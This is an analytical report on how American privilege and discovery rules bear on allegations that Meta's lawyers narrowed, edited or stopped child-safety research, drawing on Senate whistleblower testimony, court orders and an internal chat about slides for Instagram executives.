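# Legal Privilege, Lawyer Review and the Alleged Suppression of Child-Safety Research at Platforms

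## Internal research, lawsuits and what legal privilege covers

Large social media companies employ researchers to study the people who use their products. Most of this work informs ordinary design decisions, but some of it, called internal harm research here, examines whether and how the company's own product hurts its users. Researchers who have worked at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, say that company lawyers narrowed, rewrote or stopped studies of harm to children because the results could help people who were suing the company. Meta disputes this, and judges have disagreed about whether the messages that record the lawyers' advice may stay secret. The dispute depends on rules of American civil procedure that few non-lawyers know, and on how platform research works.

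### What platform researchers produce

A researcher usually starts with interviews to learn how a harm comes about. She might spend an hour with each of fifteen teenagers, asking them to scroll through their own feeds and describe what bothers them. Fifteen people are too few to show how common a problem is, so she also needs a survey, often one that appears inside the app to thousands of users and asks, for example, whether they received an unwanted sexual message in the past week. Survey answers depend on memory and candor, whereas log analysis uses the company's server records of what each account viewed, for how long and at what hour. Logs don't record how users felt, so researchers like to join them to survey answers from the same accounts.

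Experiments provide the best evidence of cause. The company gives a random group of users a changed version of the product, perhaps one without "like" counts, and compares them with everyone else. Because users were assigned at random, a later difference between the groups probably comes from the change. Outside academics can run interviews and surveys, but they rarely have the company's logs and cannot alter the product, so this work mostly does not get done unless the company does it.

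The results end up in slide decks, written reports, internal message board posts and many chat messages. Company lawyers may read the research plan or the draft report, a step known as legal review. This step has routine uses, because studies of minors raise questions about parental consent and privacy law. A researcher with no legal training may also call a feature "illegal" when she means that she dislikes it.

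In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave *The Wall Street Journal* a large collection of internal documents, including research slides on how Instagram affected teenage girls' feelings about their bodies. The newspaper published its stories before the investigation that led a group of states to sue Meta, as Ortutay (2026) recounts in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

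### Why a finding becomes evidence

People who sue over a dangerous product often have to prove what its maker knew. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first trial of a claim that social media had damaged a young user's mental health. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube shows where internal research fits. Jurors answered yes when asked whether YouTube was negligent in its design or operation, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. They also answered yes when asked whether YouTube knew, or should reasonably have known, that its product was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way.

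A dated slide reporting harm to minors bears directly on whether the company knew of the harm, and an experiment may also bear on causation. The words "should reasonably have known" matter just as much for the incentives at issue here, because they mean that a company can lose on the question of knowledge even if it has no study in its files. Avoiding research therefore removes one kind of proof but does not remove the liability.

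Lawyers use research differently in deception claims. To prove deception, a state's lawyers compare the company's public statements with what its own staff had found by the same date. The states accused Meta of misleading families about the existence and severity of the risks, according to the California Attorney General's summary in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

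Most of the evidence comes from three sets of lawsuits. The federal multidistrict case (MDL 3047) groups suits before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in the Northern District of California. Calvert (2025), in *Federal Multidistrict Litigation and Social Media Addiction*, put their number at more than 2,000. They include a suit that 29 states brought in 2023, which Meta settled for up to $17 billion in August 2026, eight days after trial began. The California coordinated case (JCCP 5255) gathers thousands of similar suits before Judge Carolyn Kuhl in state court in Los Angeles. It produced a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube in March 2026 (Daily Journal, *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million*). The District of Columbia sued Meta in D.C. Superior Court in October 2023. According to the Alabama Attorney General (2026), the states' settlement also resolved the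 District's claims.

### The path of a document through a lawsuit

Once a lawsuit is under way or reasonably foreseeable, a company must preserve relevant documents, a duty known as a litigation hold. In practice, its lawyers tell employees to stop deleting records and its engineers switch off automatic deletion. Breaching the duty by destroying or significantly altering evidence is called spoliation. Allman (2010), in *Preservation and Spoliation Revisited*, describes the duty as one that judges created through the common law to prevent spoliation.

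Federal courts now have a written standard for lost electronic files, Rule 37(e). *Amended Rule 37(e)* sets out its text. A judge may act only if the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep the file and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss hurt the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the damage. Severe penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the missing file was unfavorable to the company, require a finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

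A litigation hold applies to material that exists. It does not require anyone to run a new survey, and a lawyer who advises against starting one has not destroyed anything. Telling a researcher to delete a result from a finished file is much riskier, at least where no earlier copy survives.

Once a suit begins, it moves into discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. Employees answer questions under oath in depositions. Reviewers for the company go through its files and withhold whatever they think is covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications made to get or give legal advice out of evidence. They must list each withheld item in a privilege log and describe it well enough for the opponent to judge the claim without learning the contents.

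Reviewers working through very large collections sometimes miss privileged documents. If the company claims that a document it has already handed over is privileged, it can demand its return, which is called a clawback. The opponent has to stop using the document but can ask a judge to reject the claim. The judge may then read the document privately, in what lawyers call in camera review.

The District of Columbia's suit went through all of these steps, and the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* gives the dates. Meta began producing documents in January 2024. Between March and August 2025, the District's lawyers found four that seemed to contain legal advice and alerted Meta, which clawed them back. On August 18, the District asked the court to find that no privilege applied. Its lawyers no longer had the documents, and parts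 of their motion describe the contents from memory. Judge Yvonne Williams read all four in camera and ruled on October 23, 2025, about 21 months after the first production.

### What the privilege protects

The leading case on attorney-client privilege for companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In January 1976 accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, sent a questionnaire to the company's managers abroad. He and outside lawyers then interviewed those managers and about 33 other employees. When the Internal Revenue Service demanded the answers and the interview notes, Upjohn refused to hand them over.

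An appeals court had sided largely with the government. It reasoned that only the senior people who could act on a lawyer's advice, the "control group", counted as the client, and that a wider rule would create a broad "zone of silence" over corporate affairs. The Supreme Court rejected that test. The justices wrote that the privilege is meant to encourage "full and frank communication" between lawyers and clients, and that a lawyer cannot give sound advice without the facts. Employees well below the top of a corporation often have those facts, and their own actions can get the company into legal trouble. An email from a staff researcher to a company lawyer can therefore be privileged.

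The Court declined to write a general rule but listed the facts that had persuaded it. Upjohn's employees were communicating, on their superiors' instructions, with company lawyers acting as lawyers. The communications concerned matters within the employees' own jobs, the employees knew that the company wanted legal advice, and the company kept their answers confidential. Richmond's *Understanding the Crime–Fraud Exception to the Attorney–Client Privilege and Work Product Immunity* gives a shorter test from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. Under that test, the privilege attaches to a communication made in confidence between privileged persons (client, lawyer and their agents) to obtain or provide legal assistance.

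Whoever claims the privilege has to prove each element. Copying a lawyer on a message or labeling it "privileged" is not enough, and the privilege does not cover a lawyer's business advice. The privilege belongs to the client, which at a company is the company itself, so a researcher who is willing to make her correspondence with its lawyers public generally cannot waive the privilege.

The privilege never covers the underlying facts. An employee may refuse to say what she told the lawyer, but she may not refuse to say what she knows merely because she also told it to the lawyer. In *Upjohn*, the government had a list of everyone the lawyers had questioned, and its agents had already interviewed about 25 of them. Litigants sometimes read too much into the Court's statement that facts are not privileged. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another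 Litigant Astray* (2025), describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who cited that statement to try to get the notes of a county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. Under *Upjohn*, an opponent may ask witnesses about the events, but the statement about facts does not entitle the opponent to obtain the lawyer's notes of what they told him.

The Court reasoned that because the privilege protects communications and not facts, it leaves an opponent no worse off than if the conversation with the lawyer had never taken place. That works well for bribes, since Upjohn's managers knew about the payments whether or not Thomas asked. It works less well for research, where the facts exist only if somebody runs the study. If a lawyer's advice leads a team to drop a question from a survey, an opponent can establish that the question was dropped, but nobody can learn the answers users would have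 given if the conversation had never taken place.

The Court made the argument on the other side in a footnote. The government had said that companies would consult lawyers anyway, out of fear of liability. The justices replied that even if companies still carried out internal investigations, the depth and quality of those investigations would suffer without the privilege. They cited no data for this prediction, which could be wrong, but it is the main reason for letting companies keep their conversations with lawyers secret.

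### Work product, mixed purposes and fraud

Work product is a separate protection for material that lawyers, or people working for them or their client, prepare in anticipation of a lawsuit. The Supreme Court established it in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), reasoning that lawyers need some privacy to prepare a case and that the other side should not rely on their work to build its own. It isn't limited to communications, so it can cover a statistical analysis that a consultant runs for the defense. It is weaker than the privilege in that an opponent can obtain factual work product by showing a substantial need for it and no way to get the equivalent without undue hardship, although courts very rarely order disclosure of the lawyer's own opinions and theories. Documents that a company would have created even without the prospect of a lawsuit do not qualify, so a routine user survey is not work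 product, even if it later matters in court.

Many messages between researchers and lawyers mix legal and business concerns. Federal courts in California judge these messages by the primary-purpose test, which the Ninth Circuit adopted in *In re Grand Jury* (2022). Under this test, the privilege applies only if the main purpose of the communication was legal advice. The company and the law firm in that case wanted a looser test, taken from work-product law, that would cover any communication made because of the need for legal advice. The judges refused, partly because that test would encourage companies to include lawyers in every business decision to shield it from later scrutiny. They left open whether it is enough for legal advice to be one of several primary purposes, as the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has held, but thought this would change the result only in very close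 cases.

The crime-fraud exception removes the protection altogether. According to Richmond, the party seeking the documents must show that the client was committing or planning a crime or fraud when it consulted the lawyer, and that the communications furthered it. Courts describe the required proof differently, but many require probable cause or a reasonable basis, which is less than showing that the fraud more likely than not took place. Some courts also apply the exception to other serious misconduct, and the D.C. Superior Court is bound by a broader rule of this kind.

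### One finding, followed through

In an invented example, a researcher at a platform surveys 5,000 teenage users, and 12 percent report seeing posts about self-harm in the past week. She writes this up in a draft, adding that the company "is violating" a children's privacy statute. Then she emails a company lawyer to ask whether the finding creates a duty to warn parents, and attaches the draft. The lawyer strikes out the sentence about the statute and explains in a comment why the survey does not support it. The researcher sends the revised report to the team that runs the feed, which has to decide whether to change the feed.

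Privilege does not protect the finding. Opponents can get the survey data in discovery and ask her about the 12 percent under oath. They can also get the draft in her own folder, because she wrote it for business reasons before any lawyer was involved, and sending a copy to the lawyer does not make the original privileged.

Her email is normally privileged because she wrote it in confidence, as part of her job, to get legal advice. If she had written to three product managers about the color of a chart and copied the lawyer, that email would not be privileged.

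The lawyer's edit is normally privileged too, because the deletion and the comment are legal advice. Privilege is less certain if he also softened the 12 percent figure to make the report more agreeable to executives. A judge would then have to determine the main purpose of his markup. If that purpose was to help the company deceive someone, the crime-fraud exception could apply.

The revised report is normally not privileged, even if a lawyer influenced its wording, because it is a business document that went to a product team for a product decision.

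If the researcher did not overwrite the old text, opponents who obtain both versions can compare them and see exactly which sentence was removed. They normally cannot get the comment explaining why. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang made much the same distinction in the federal case in May 2026, as the Daily Journal reported in *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). Meta had to produce further versions of a disputed slide deck but could withhold an employee's exchanges with lawyers about altering it. In the edited text, a lawyer's correction of a legal mistake can look just like a lawyer's removal of an inconvenient result, and the message that would distinguish them is usually privileged.

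## Testimony by Meta's virtual-reality researchers, and Meta's reply

In September 2025, a group of Meta researchers told Congress that company lawyers had decided what researchers could ask users and what they could report. Meta says its lawyers only gave advice. The group had worked on Meta's virtual-reality (VR) products, which include headsets that cover the user's eyes and ears, and apps such as Horizon Worlds, where people meet strangers through animated bodies called avatars. Researchers who received lawyers' instructions may have heard the reasons for changes to a report, which the report itself rarely gives.

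### The disclosure and the hearing

Six current and former employees filed a disclosure with Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents them. *The Washington Post* published its account on September 8, 2025. *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?* (Crouse, 2025) describes the newspaper's sources as two current and two former employees, so the story may not have drawn on all six.

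Two of the six testified under oath the next day before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy and technology. Jason Sattizahn, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024 and led research on abuse and safety in VR from early 2022. Cayce Savage worked there from 2019 to 2023 and, for a time, was the only researcher studying whether Meta's VR software was safe for children. Both submitted written statements and later answered senators' questions in writing. Meta sent no witness. Its spokespeople gave its side, mainly in replies to the *Post*. Savage quotes and answers those replies one by one in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*.

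Each of the six gave a sworn declaration, and Sattizahn writes in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that the supporting documents run to thousands of pages. Few of these are public, but a letter that ten senators sent to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on September 16 gives some idea of what they contain (U.S. Senate, 2025). Its footnotes cite declarations and exhibits under code names. "Alpha" is Sattizahn, and "Beta" appears to be Savage. Claims footnoted to an exhibit rest on a document the senators had, while those footnoted only to a declaration rest on a witness's sworn statement.

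### Who controlled the studies

Both witnesses date the change to late 2021, after Frances Haugen's disclosures. In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) wrote, "I was given a legal counterpart to scrutinize everything that I did." In her written answers, she added that lawyers rejected whole topics as too "sensitive" or "risky", edited survey questions and interview guides, removed findings from reports or made them vaguer, and decided which colleagues could read the reports. Sattizahn said that lawyers edited the results of nearly every report he published after 2021. According to Rev's transcript, *Meta Whistleblower Hearing*, he described a lawyer opening a finished report with him and telling him which slides and lines to take out.

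The researchers are describing their own work, and some documents support them. The U.S. Senate letter cites exhibits for a "Social Issues Protocol", which required extra advance review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. It cites other exhibits and declarations for the claim that lawyers altered and blocked studies of teen safety. The protocol shows that Meta had a special review process, but without the other exhibits, an outsider can't tell how often that process changed a result.

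Meta told the *Post* that its lawyers cannot approve or reject studies and never edit research results. It said that lawyers make suggestions and research leaders decide which studies to run. Savage calls this "wholly untrue". But the two sides may partly be describing the same arrangement. Savage writes that research leaders repeatedly told her team to defer to the lawyers, and Sattizahn testified that his manager agreed with his objections but said they had to listen to legal anyway. A research leader could make every formal decision while the lawyer's advice determined the outcome. The accounts of editing are harder to reconcile, because Sattizahn testified that lawyers sometimes altered findings themselves. A report's version history could show who made a given change.

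Sattizahn also told senators that lawyers had threatened him and Savage by suggesting that the two would not want to "have to testify publicly" if the research got out. His written answers describe a similar conversation and then explain what he "understood that to mean". The threat is therefore his interpretation of words he heard firsthand. A lawyer simply explaining how lawsuits work might also warn a researcher that she could have to testify because of her report.

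The witnesses' clearest examples of stopped studies do not involve a lawyer's veto. Savage proposed Project Horton, a study of how Meta could learn its users' real ages. She confirmed at the hearing that the chief technology officer had approved it with a budget of more than $1 million, and said that Meta then canceled it without explanation. To her knowledge, only Zuckerberg could have overruled that approval. In a further declaration, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Addendum to Hidden Harms* (2026), Sattizahn also infers from what managers told him that Zuckerberg made the decision, and adds that lawyers had altered the study's design before the cancellation. Neither witness claims to have seen Zuckerberg make the decision.

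Meta said the leaders of the VR research team dropped Horton because the company was already developing parental controls and planned to ask users to enter their birth dates. Savage replied that Meta had released those parental controls before it approved Horton, so they could not have been a new reason to cancel it.

Sattizahn's declaration describes a second cancellation, on April 8, 2024. He had designed a study of how to keep users safe when Meta showed Instagram videos inside its headsets. Managers first called the project "not viable". The research director later said it concerned users aged 10 to 12. Sattizahn emailed back that the first point of his research brief excluded that age group, and he says he got no reply. The email and the brief could confirm that the stated reason was wrong, but they could not establish the real reason.

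### Questions removed from surveys

Some of the testimony concerns data that Meta chose not to collect. In January 2023 Sattizahn launched a survey of VR users. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he says that 44 percent reported some harm in the previous three weeks. The harms ranged from rudeness (39 percent) to racism (17 percent) and physical sexual advances (14 percent). Harm in VR had caused anxiety or stress for 47 percent of women and 23 percent of men.

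After these results, Sattizahn says, a company lawyer told him to remove every question about emotional or psychological harm from future surveys. He says that when he objected, she answered, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." His memory may be the only record of this spoken remark, but comparing the questionnaires from before and after would show whether the questions were removed. Meta's general answer is that research leaders set the scope of their projects.

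He also says that Meta told him to present the harm as common to the whole industry instead of naming Meta. If so, the instruction made the report less accurate, because a survey of Meta's own users cannot support a claim about the industry.

Senator Amy Klobuchar said his survey results showed 36 percent of users reporting unwanted sexual advances "every time or often". When she asked him how common sexual harassment was, he recalled a range of about 10 to 20 percent and said he would have to check. The figures may come from different questions or different studies, and the survey itself would also help clarify this.

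Savage says lawyers told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing in VR. She therefore cannot say how many children are harmed, and she relied partly on public app reviews. Meta objected that such reviews are a poor guide to users' ages. Savage replied that she used them to learn what was happening to children, not to estimate ages. According to the U.S. Senate letter, which cites only declarations on this point, researchers also could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image.

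### Children under 13

American privacy law gives companies a reason to be careful about learning that a user is under 13. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) applies to services aimed at children, and to general services that have actual knowledge that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. These services must notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent. A survey in which parents mention their eight-year-old's headset could help show that the company knew a child was using it.

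Savage believes Meta avoided this knowledge because it would have had to remove many accounts, which would have lowered the usage figures it reports to investors. She is inferring that motive, but she has direct knowledge of the obstacles to her own research. Meta was planning to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, in an effort called Project Salsa, and she needed to interview children aged 10 to 12. Her legal counterpart took several months just to identify a way to do this, and Savage says the lawyers never gave permission. She says they also told her to remove unprompted mentions of users under 13.

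Written messages support part of this. Senator Richard Blumenthal read several aloud from the *Post*'s article. In 2023 a Meta lawyer offered to help a researcher reword a survey of parents to "avoid these types of responses", but advised that they could not destroy the answers they already had. On another occasion the lawyer suggested wording to ensure that "participants do not volunteer information about users under 13". When the researcher said he had not asked adults directly whether their children used the headsets, the lawyer replied, "Okay, that's great."

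The researcher wrote in his affidavit that he took this as advice to avoid data that could implicate Meta with regulators. Meta said the lawyer was helping him keep to the approved purpose of his study, which did not include information about children under 13. Companies have good reasons not to collect personal data that a study doesn't need, but Meta's explanation leaves open who set the purpose and why it left those children out. The messages also show the lawyer treating existing answers differently from future ones, as the duty to preserve evidence allows.

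Meta also said it has had "no blanket prohibition" on research about people under 13 and that it consulted children and parents when it designed accounts for 10-to-12-year-olds. Both witnesses answer that they never alleged a blanket ban. Savage says Meta made research with anyone under 18 very difficult. Meta could have consulted some children for product design and still refused her requests.

There is outside evidence that minors used Horizon Worlds when it was officially for adults only. The Senate Judiciary Committee printed a study that, judging by its file name, came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Researchers recorded 100 visits to the app and identified minors in 66 of them, mostly from what users said about their age or how their voices sounded. They also recorded 19 incidents of adults abusing minors. The study supports what Savage says about the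 product, but it is not evidence about Meta's lawyers.

### The interview in Germany

The most serious allegation concerns an interview in Germany, where Meta resumed headset sales in late 2022 after a two-year ban over its handling of user data. Meta sent a team to study safety there, and Sattizahn testified that they visited a mother and her son to ask how the family used the headsets. The son told them that strangers in VR had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was about eight or nine, and asked him for nude photos. Sattizahn says that Meta tried to stop the questioning, but the horrified mother kept asking her son to go on. "Afterwards we were asked to delete all of our notes and recordings," he told the senators.

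Other accounts differ in some details. PBS (2025), summarizing the *Post*, reports that strangers had propositioned the teenager as well as his brother, that Sattizahn's supervisor ordered the deletion of the recording, and that the final report left out the specific allegations. Blumenthal blamed the deletion on monitors from the legal department, while Sattizahn's written statement says only that "Meta" demanded it. If the order came from a supervisor, this episode is weaker evidence about lawyers than it seemed at the hearing.

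Sattizahn witnessed the order himself, but he learned of the abuse from the older brother. The U.S. Senate letter cites two declarations and no exhibit for the broader claim that Meta deleted families' reports of abuse. It cites exhibits in a sentence that lists the "destruction of data" among several practices, but these exhibits are not public. The supervisor, the moderator and the mother could all confirm or contradict Sattizahn's account.

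According to the passages Savage quotes, Meta neither confirmed nor directly disputed the events. It said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with COPPA and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Dani Lever, a spokeswoman, said a company must delete information it collected from children under 13 without verifiable consent from a parent or guardian.

Both witnesses reject this. They say the rules apply only when a company collects data directly from a child or holds information that identifies one, and that the team did neither. They add that the mother gave explicit consent anyway.

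They have a strong case on COPPA, which covers personal information that online services collect from children under 13, not a conversation with a mother and her teenage son in their home. Their reading of the GDPR is too narrow. The European law covers any information about an identifiable person, whoever supplied it, and a recording of a boy's mother and brother talking about him could easily identify him. Meta would therefore have needed a legal basis for keeping the recording and could have kept it only as long as necessary. But the GDPR does not automatically require deletion when parental consent is missing, because consent is only one of several legal bases. The mother may also have given consent.

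Deleting the recording may have protected the boy's privacy, but privacy is an even weaker defense for leaving the finding out of the final report. A sentence saying that strangers had propositioned a child under ten in a German household, without his name or location, would have identified nobody.

Sattizahn also said at the hearing that researchers have to delete all their underlying data within 90 days. Under that rule, unless a litigation hold required Meta to keep the recording, it would have been deleted fairly soon without any special order, and the finding could have lasted only in the written report.

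### Deniability as a motive

The researchers say that all of this had one purpose. Inquirer's *Former Meta researchers*, a news agency report, quotes their claim that the legal team tried to "establish plausible deniability", meaning that Meta could later say it had not known about a harm. The best evidence for this is Sattizahn's testimony that his legal partners said "dozens of times" that certain data was too risky to have, because an outside audit would then reveal that Meta knew about the harms. If he remembers this correctly, the lawyers stated their reason to him directly.

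His account of outside contractors is also partly first-hand. He says lawyers required him to use contractors to collect data and told him this was because the contractors could erase anything "too sensitive". He goes further in his written statement, alleging that Meta used contractors so that it could claim ignorance. This would have been an unreliable legal strategy, because a company usually has to hand over files that it has the right to demand from a contractor.

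Senator Ashley Moody described Meta guidance that offered researchers two ways to limit risk. They could involve lawyers, so that privilege would protect their communications from "adverse parties", or write more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Both witnesses confirmed her description. An internal document quoted by the *Post* said Meta had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of conducting and sharing sensitive research.

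Meta said that there is nothing controversial about lawyers explaining privilege to researchers, and that the changes after 2021 were meant to make research accurate and useful for product decisions. Savage says that research managers and her legal counterpart told her at the time that the changes would protect researchers if their work leaked. Lawyers also told her that the aim was to "mitigate risk" to Meta. Both explanations could be true, because a company can want both accurate reports and fewer damaging ones.

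The most revealing parts of this testimony describe conversations between lawyers and employees, which Meta can claim are privileged. Senators could hear about them at a hearing, but judges later had to decide whether Sattizahn could testify at trial.

### The 180 studies

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being on its VR platforms since 2022. That is about four a month up to the hearing, and would be a strong answer to a claim that Meta had stopped studying harm in VR.

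The witnesses did not say that. Sattizahn writes that the six whistleblowers conducted many of these studies themselves, under the restrictions they describe. Savage points out that Meta does not always complete the studies it approves, since it approved Project Horton and then canceled it. She also asks how many of the studies were about children. At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked why a company that wanted to avoid knowledge would study harm at all. Sattizahn answered that Meta needed some research to create a "paper trail". That explanation is hard to test because it would fit many studies as well as few.

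A list of the studies would be more useful than the total, especially if it showed each proposal as the researcher submitted it and as Meta approved it. The senators' letter asked for much of this. It requested, by October 15, 2025, every application involving minors under the Social Issues Protocol, with the reasons for any rejection or required change. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), the official hearing record, lists no submission from Meta.

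Meta's other general answer was that the allegations rest on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Sattizahn replies that six people from different parts of the company described the same pattern over nearly a decade. Meta's objection still has some force, because the six chose to come forward and selected the documents they submitted, so their experience may not be typical of Meta's researchers. Meta has the complete files and could show what the six left out.

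### The weight of the testimony

Congress has collected this evidence but has not issued a finding on it in the records described here. A House panel entered both witnesses' testimony and written answers into its record in December 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The same Senate subcommittee held another hearing on social media in May 2026, but it was about jury verdicts, including the one in the Los Angeles case that Rachel Lanier says she tried (*Testimony of Rachel Lanier*, 2026). The questions jurors answered about YouTube in that case concerned a dangerous product, not suppressed VR research. The complaint to the FTC is also an allegation, and the states settled with Meta before a verdict.

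Testimony under oath is good evidence of what a witness saw and heard, because lying is a crime. The two witnesses worked in different research areas and described the same kind of legal review. They are not fully independent, since they discussed the problem as colleagues and have the same representatives. Meta's lawyers did not cross-examine them at the hearing. Sattizahn may also have a grievance. According to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta fired Sattizahn six months after he warned managers about possible COPPA violations. A grievance could have biased his testimony, but the firing could also have been retaliation for an accurate warning. His grievance would not explain why Savage, or colleagues still employed at Meta, made similar claims.

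The witnesses know much less about what happened outside Meta's virtual-reality work. Savage says that researchers on Instagram and other products told her about similar interference, and that she saw some of it herself. Sattizahn called the deference to lawyers "pure Meta", but he based this on his time at Sony PlayStation and on conversations with people who had worked at companies such as Google, which is thin evidence about the rest of the industry.

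The researchers testified that Meta restricted research for reasons that included concerns about outside audits, regulators, leaks to the press, its reputation and the loss of underage users. A company would have most of these concerns even if it did not fear being sued by families, so the testimony also does not isolate the effect of lawsuits.

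## What the internal messages and edited drafts show

The dispute over Meta's lawyers centers on four documents made up of messages that employees wrote during their work. These messages do not depend on memory the way much of the Senate testimony did. In each document, researchers discuss legal advice about a study or presentation on teenagers, and the advice concerns lawsuits or government investigations. The documents date from November 12, 2022 to July 7, 2023. Meta already had a duty to preserve relevant evidence by then, because the federal multidistrict case had begun in October 2022.

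### Two judges' descriptions of the four documents

Most of what the public knows about these documents comes from judges who read them in private. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court summarized all four in her October 2025 order. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang read them in the federal case, and *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes his order at length. The judges disagreed about whether Meta could keep the messages secret, and their summaries differ in emphasis.

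| Document | Judge Williams's summary | Judge Kang's summary | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Lawyers advised removing passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them | Employees discussed a possible change to the proposal for the MYST study | The wording "ultimately" stayed the same |
| 3 | Lawyers tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of lawsuits | Employees discussed with lawyers how to redesign MYST | Study documents changed, and Meta kept earlier versions |
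| 4 | Lawyers gave advice on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content | Lawyers suggested several changes to a slide deck | The deck changed, and Meta kept earlier versions |

MYST was a Meta study of teenagers. According to the District of Columbia's lawyers, the advice about its proposal came from outside counsel, a law firm Meta had hired. "Developmental vulnerability" presumably means that teenagers are easier to harm than adults because they are still maturing. The reason Williams gives for objecting to the passages is that government investigators could use them, which would worry a lawyer even if every word was true. That differs from objecting that the science does not support a passage, which a lawyer could honestly do.

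The passages were apparently kept, since an employee wrote that the language had "ultimately" not changed. Kang inferred that people had tried other wording while drafting and then dropped it. This fits Meta's claim that its lawyers advise and its research leaders decide. The remark does not show who kept the passages in or whether they had to argue for them.

The judges' accounts of Document 3 differ more. Kang examined two hidden chat messages and found nothing in them about editing or destroying evidence. He thought the record showed, at most, a discussion with lawyers about redesigning MYST. Williams wrote of efforts to "block or redesign" research. Both can be right, since a company can redesign a study without editing or destroying any existing file. But for the research itself, blocking and redesigning are very different, and only the full messages could show which the lawyers wanted.

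Meta did not dispute in the D.C. court that the messages were genuine. A spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) called them "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings. The District argued that the researchers' deposition testimony contradicted their own messages. Meta replied that the researchers had only answered general questions about lawyers' involvement in research.

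### The chat of July 7, 2023

Document 4 is almost certainly a chat that the states suing Meta showed to a federal jury in Oakland on August 25, 2026. The chat took place on July 7, 2023, the latest date among the four documents, and concerns a presentation to executives about harmful content that teenagers see. The chat includes the expressions "button up" and "limit", which Williams listed among the lawyers' instructions. The states received the full text only during the August 25 proceedings, after Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers overruled Kang's earlier decision that parts of it were privileged.

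MLex (2026), a legal news service, published the most detailed account. Members of Instagram's teen well-being team were preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product, when a company lawyer began editing the deck. At least five more lawyers soon joined her. One team member complained that the first lawyer was "tearing apart some of our strongest slides."

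On one slide, the lawyers changed a statement that teens and parents were "worried about social media" to say that they "care deeply" about it. They also took out figures comparing what teenagers and adults saw on Instagram. According to MLex, teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate.

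Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, wrote that the changes were "pretty strong" and could affect the outcome of the discussions with the executives. He asked whether the legal department wanted the team to share the slides at all. His colleague Meagan Palatino answered, "If I had to guess, they don't want a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. Later she wrote that the team apparently had to "limit their exposure to this information". She then pasted in an in-house lawyer's instruction that the team should try to get anything meant for Eulenstein or his superiors "buttoned up", so that it created no "litigation exposure risk" for him or Mosseri. Another member of the team, Cristina Foung, commented that this was "to avoid more facebook files", a reference to *The Wall Street Journal*'s stories based on Frances Haugen's documents.

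In this account, the only sentence written by a lawyer is the instruction that Palatino copied. The mention of a paper trail is Palatino's guess, and "limit their exposure to this information" is her paraphrase, which is considerably more damaging than the instruction. Williams attributed the word "limit" to Meta's lawyers. That may be right if the word also appears elsewhere in the documents, but in the reported chat it is Palatino's. "Buttoned up" usually means carefully prepared, so the lawyer may have wanted to ensure that no executive would have to defend a careless slide under oath.

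Even so, the instruction is hard to explain as a check on accuracy alone. Its stated purpose was to avoid litigation risk for two named people, and whether it applied depended on the audience's seniority, although a wrong number would mislead junior product managers too. The team already had the figures, so the company would still know them after they were taken off a slide, but removing them could make it harder to prove that Mosseri or Eulenstein personally knew. Palatino was right that executives might have to testify, since Mosseri did so twice in 2026.

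Foung's comment suggests a second motive, fear of leaks, because the Facebook Files began as a leak to the press rather than a lawsuit. Even a company that did not fear litigation might want fewer alarming slides that an employee could photograph.

Reporters in the courtroom disagreed about what the two ratios covered. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* puts suicide and self-injury in the 2.5 group along with eating disorders, and applies the 1.5 figure to content that Instagram considered "non-recommendable" to teenagers. The Jerusalem Post (2026) lists suicide under 1.5, as MLex does, and adds violent content. The original slide would resolve the disagreement. The ratios also don't show how common such content was, because 2.5 times a very small share of what people see is still small. But they compare teenagers directly with adults, and an executive deciding whether teenagers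 need different settings would want that comparison.

### What Fogu and Mosseri told the jury

When he testified, Fogu had been working at Meta for 11 years. Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, asked him about the change from "worried" to "care deeply". Fogu said, "I think it's the same thing." When Slothouber objected, Fogu said the two were related. This is not convincing, since people can care deeply about something that does not worry them.

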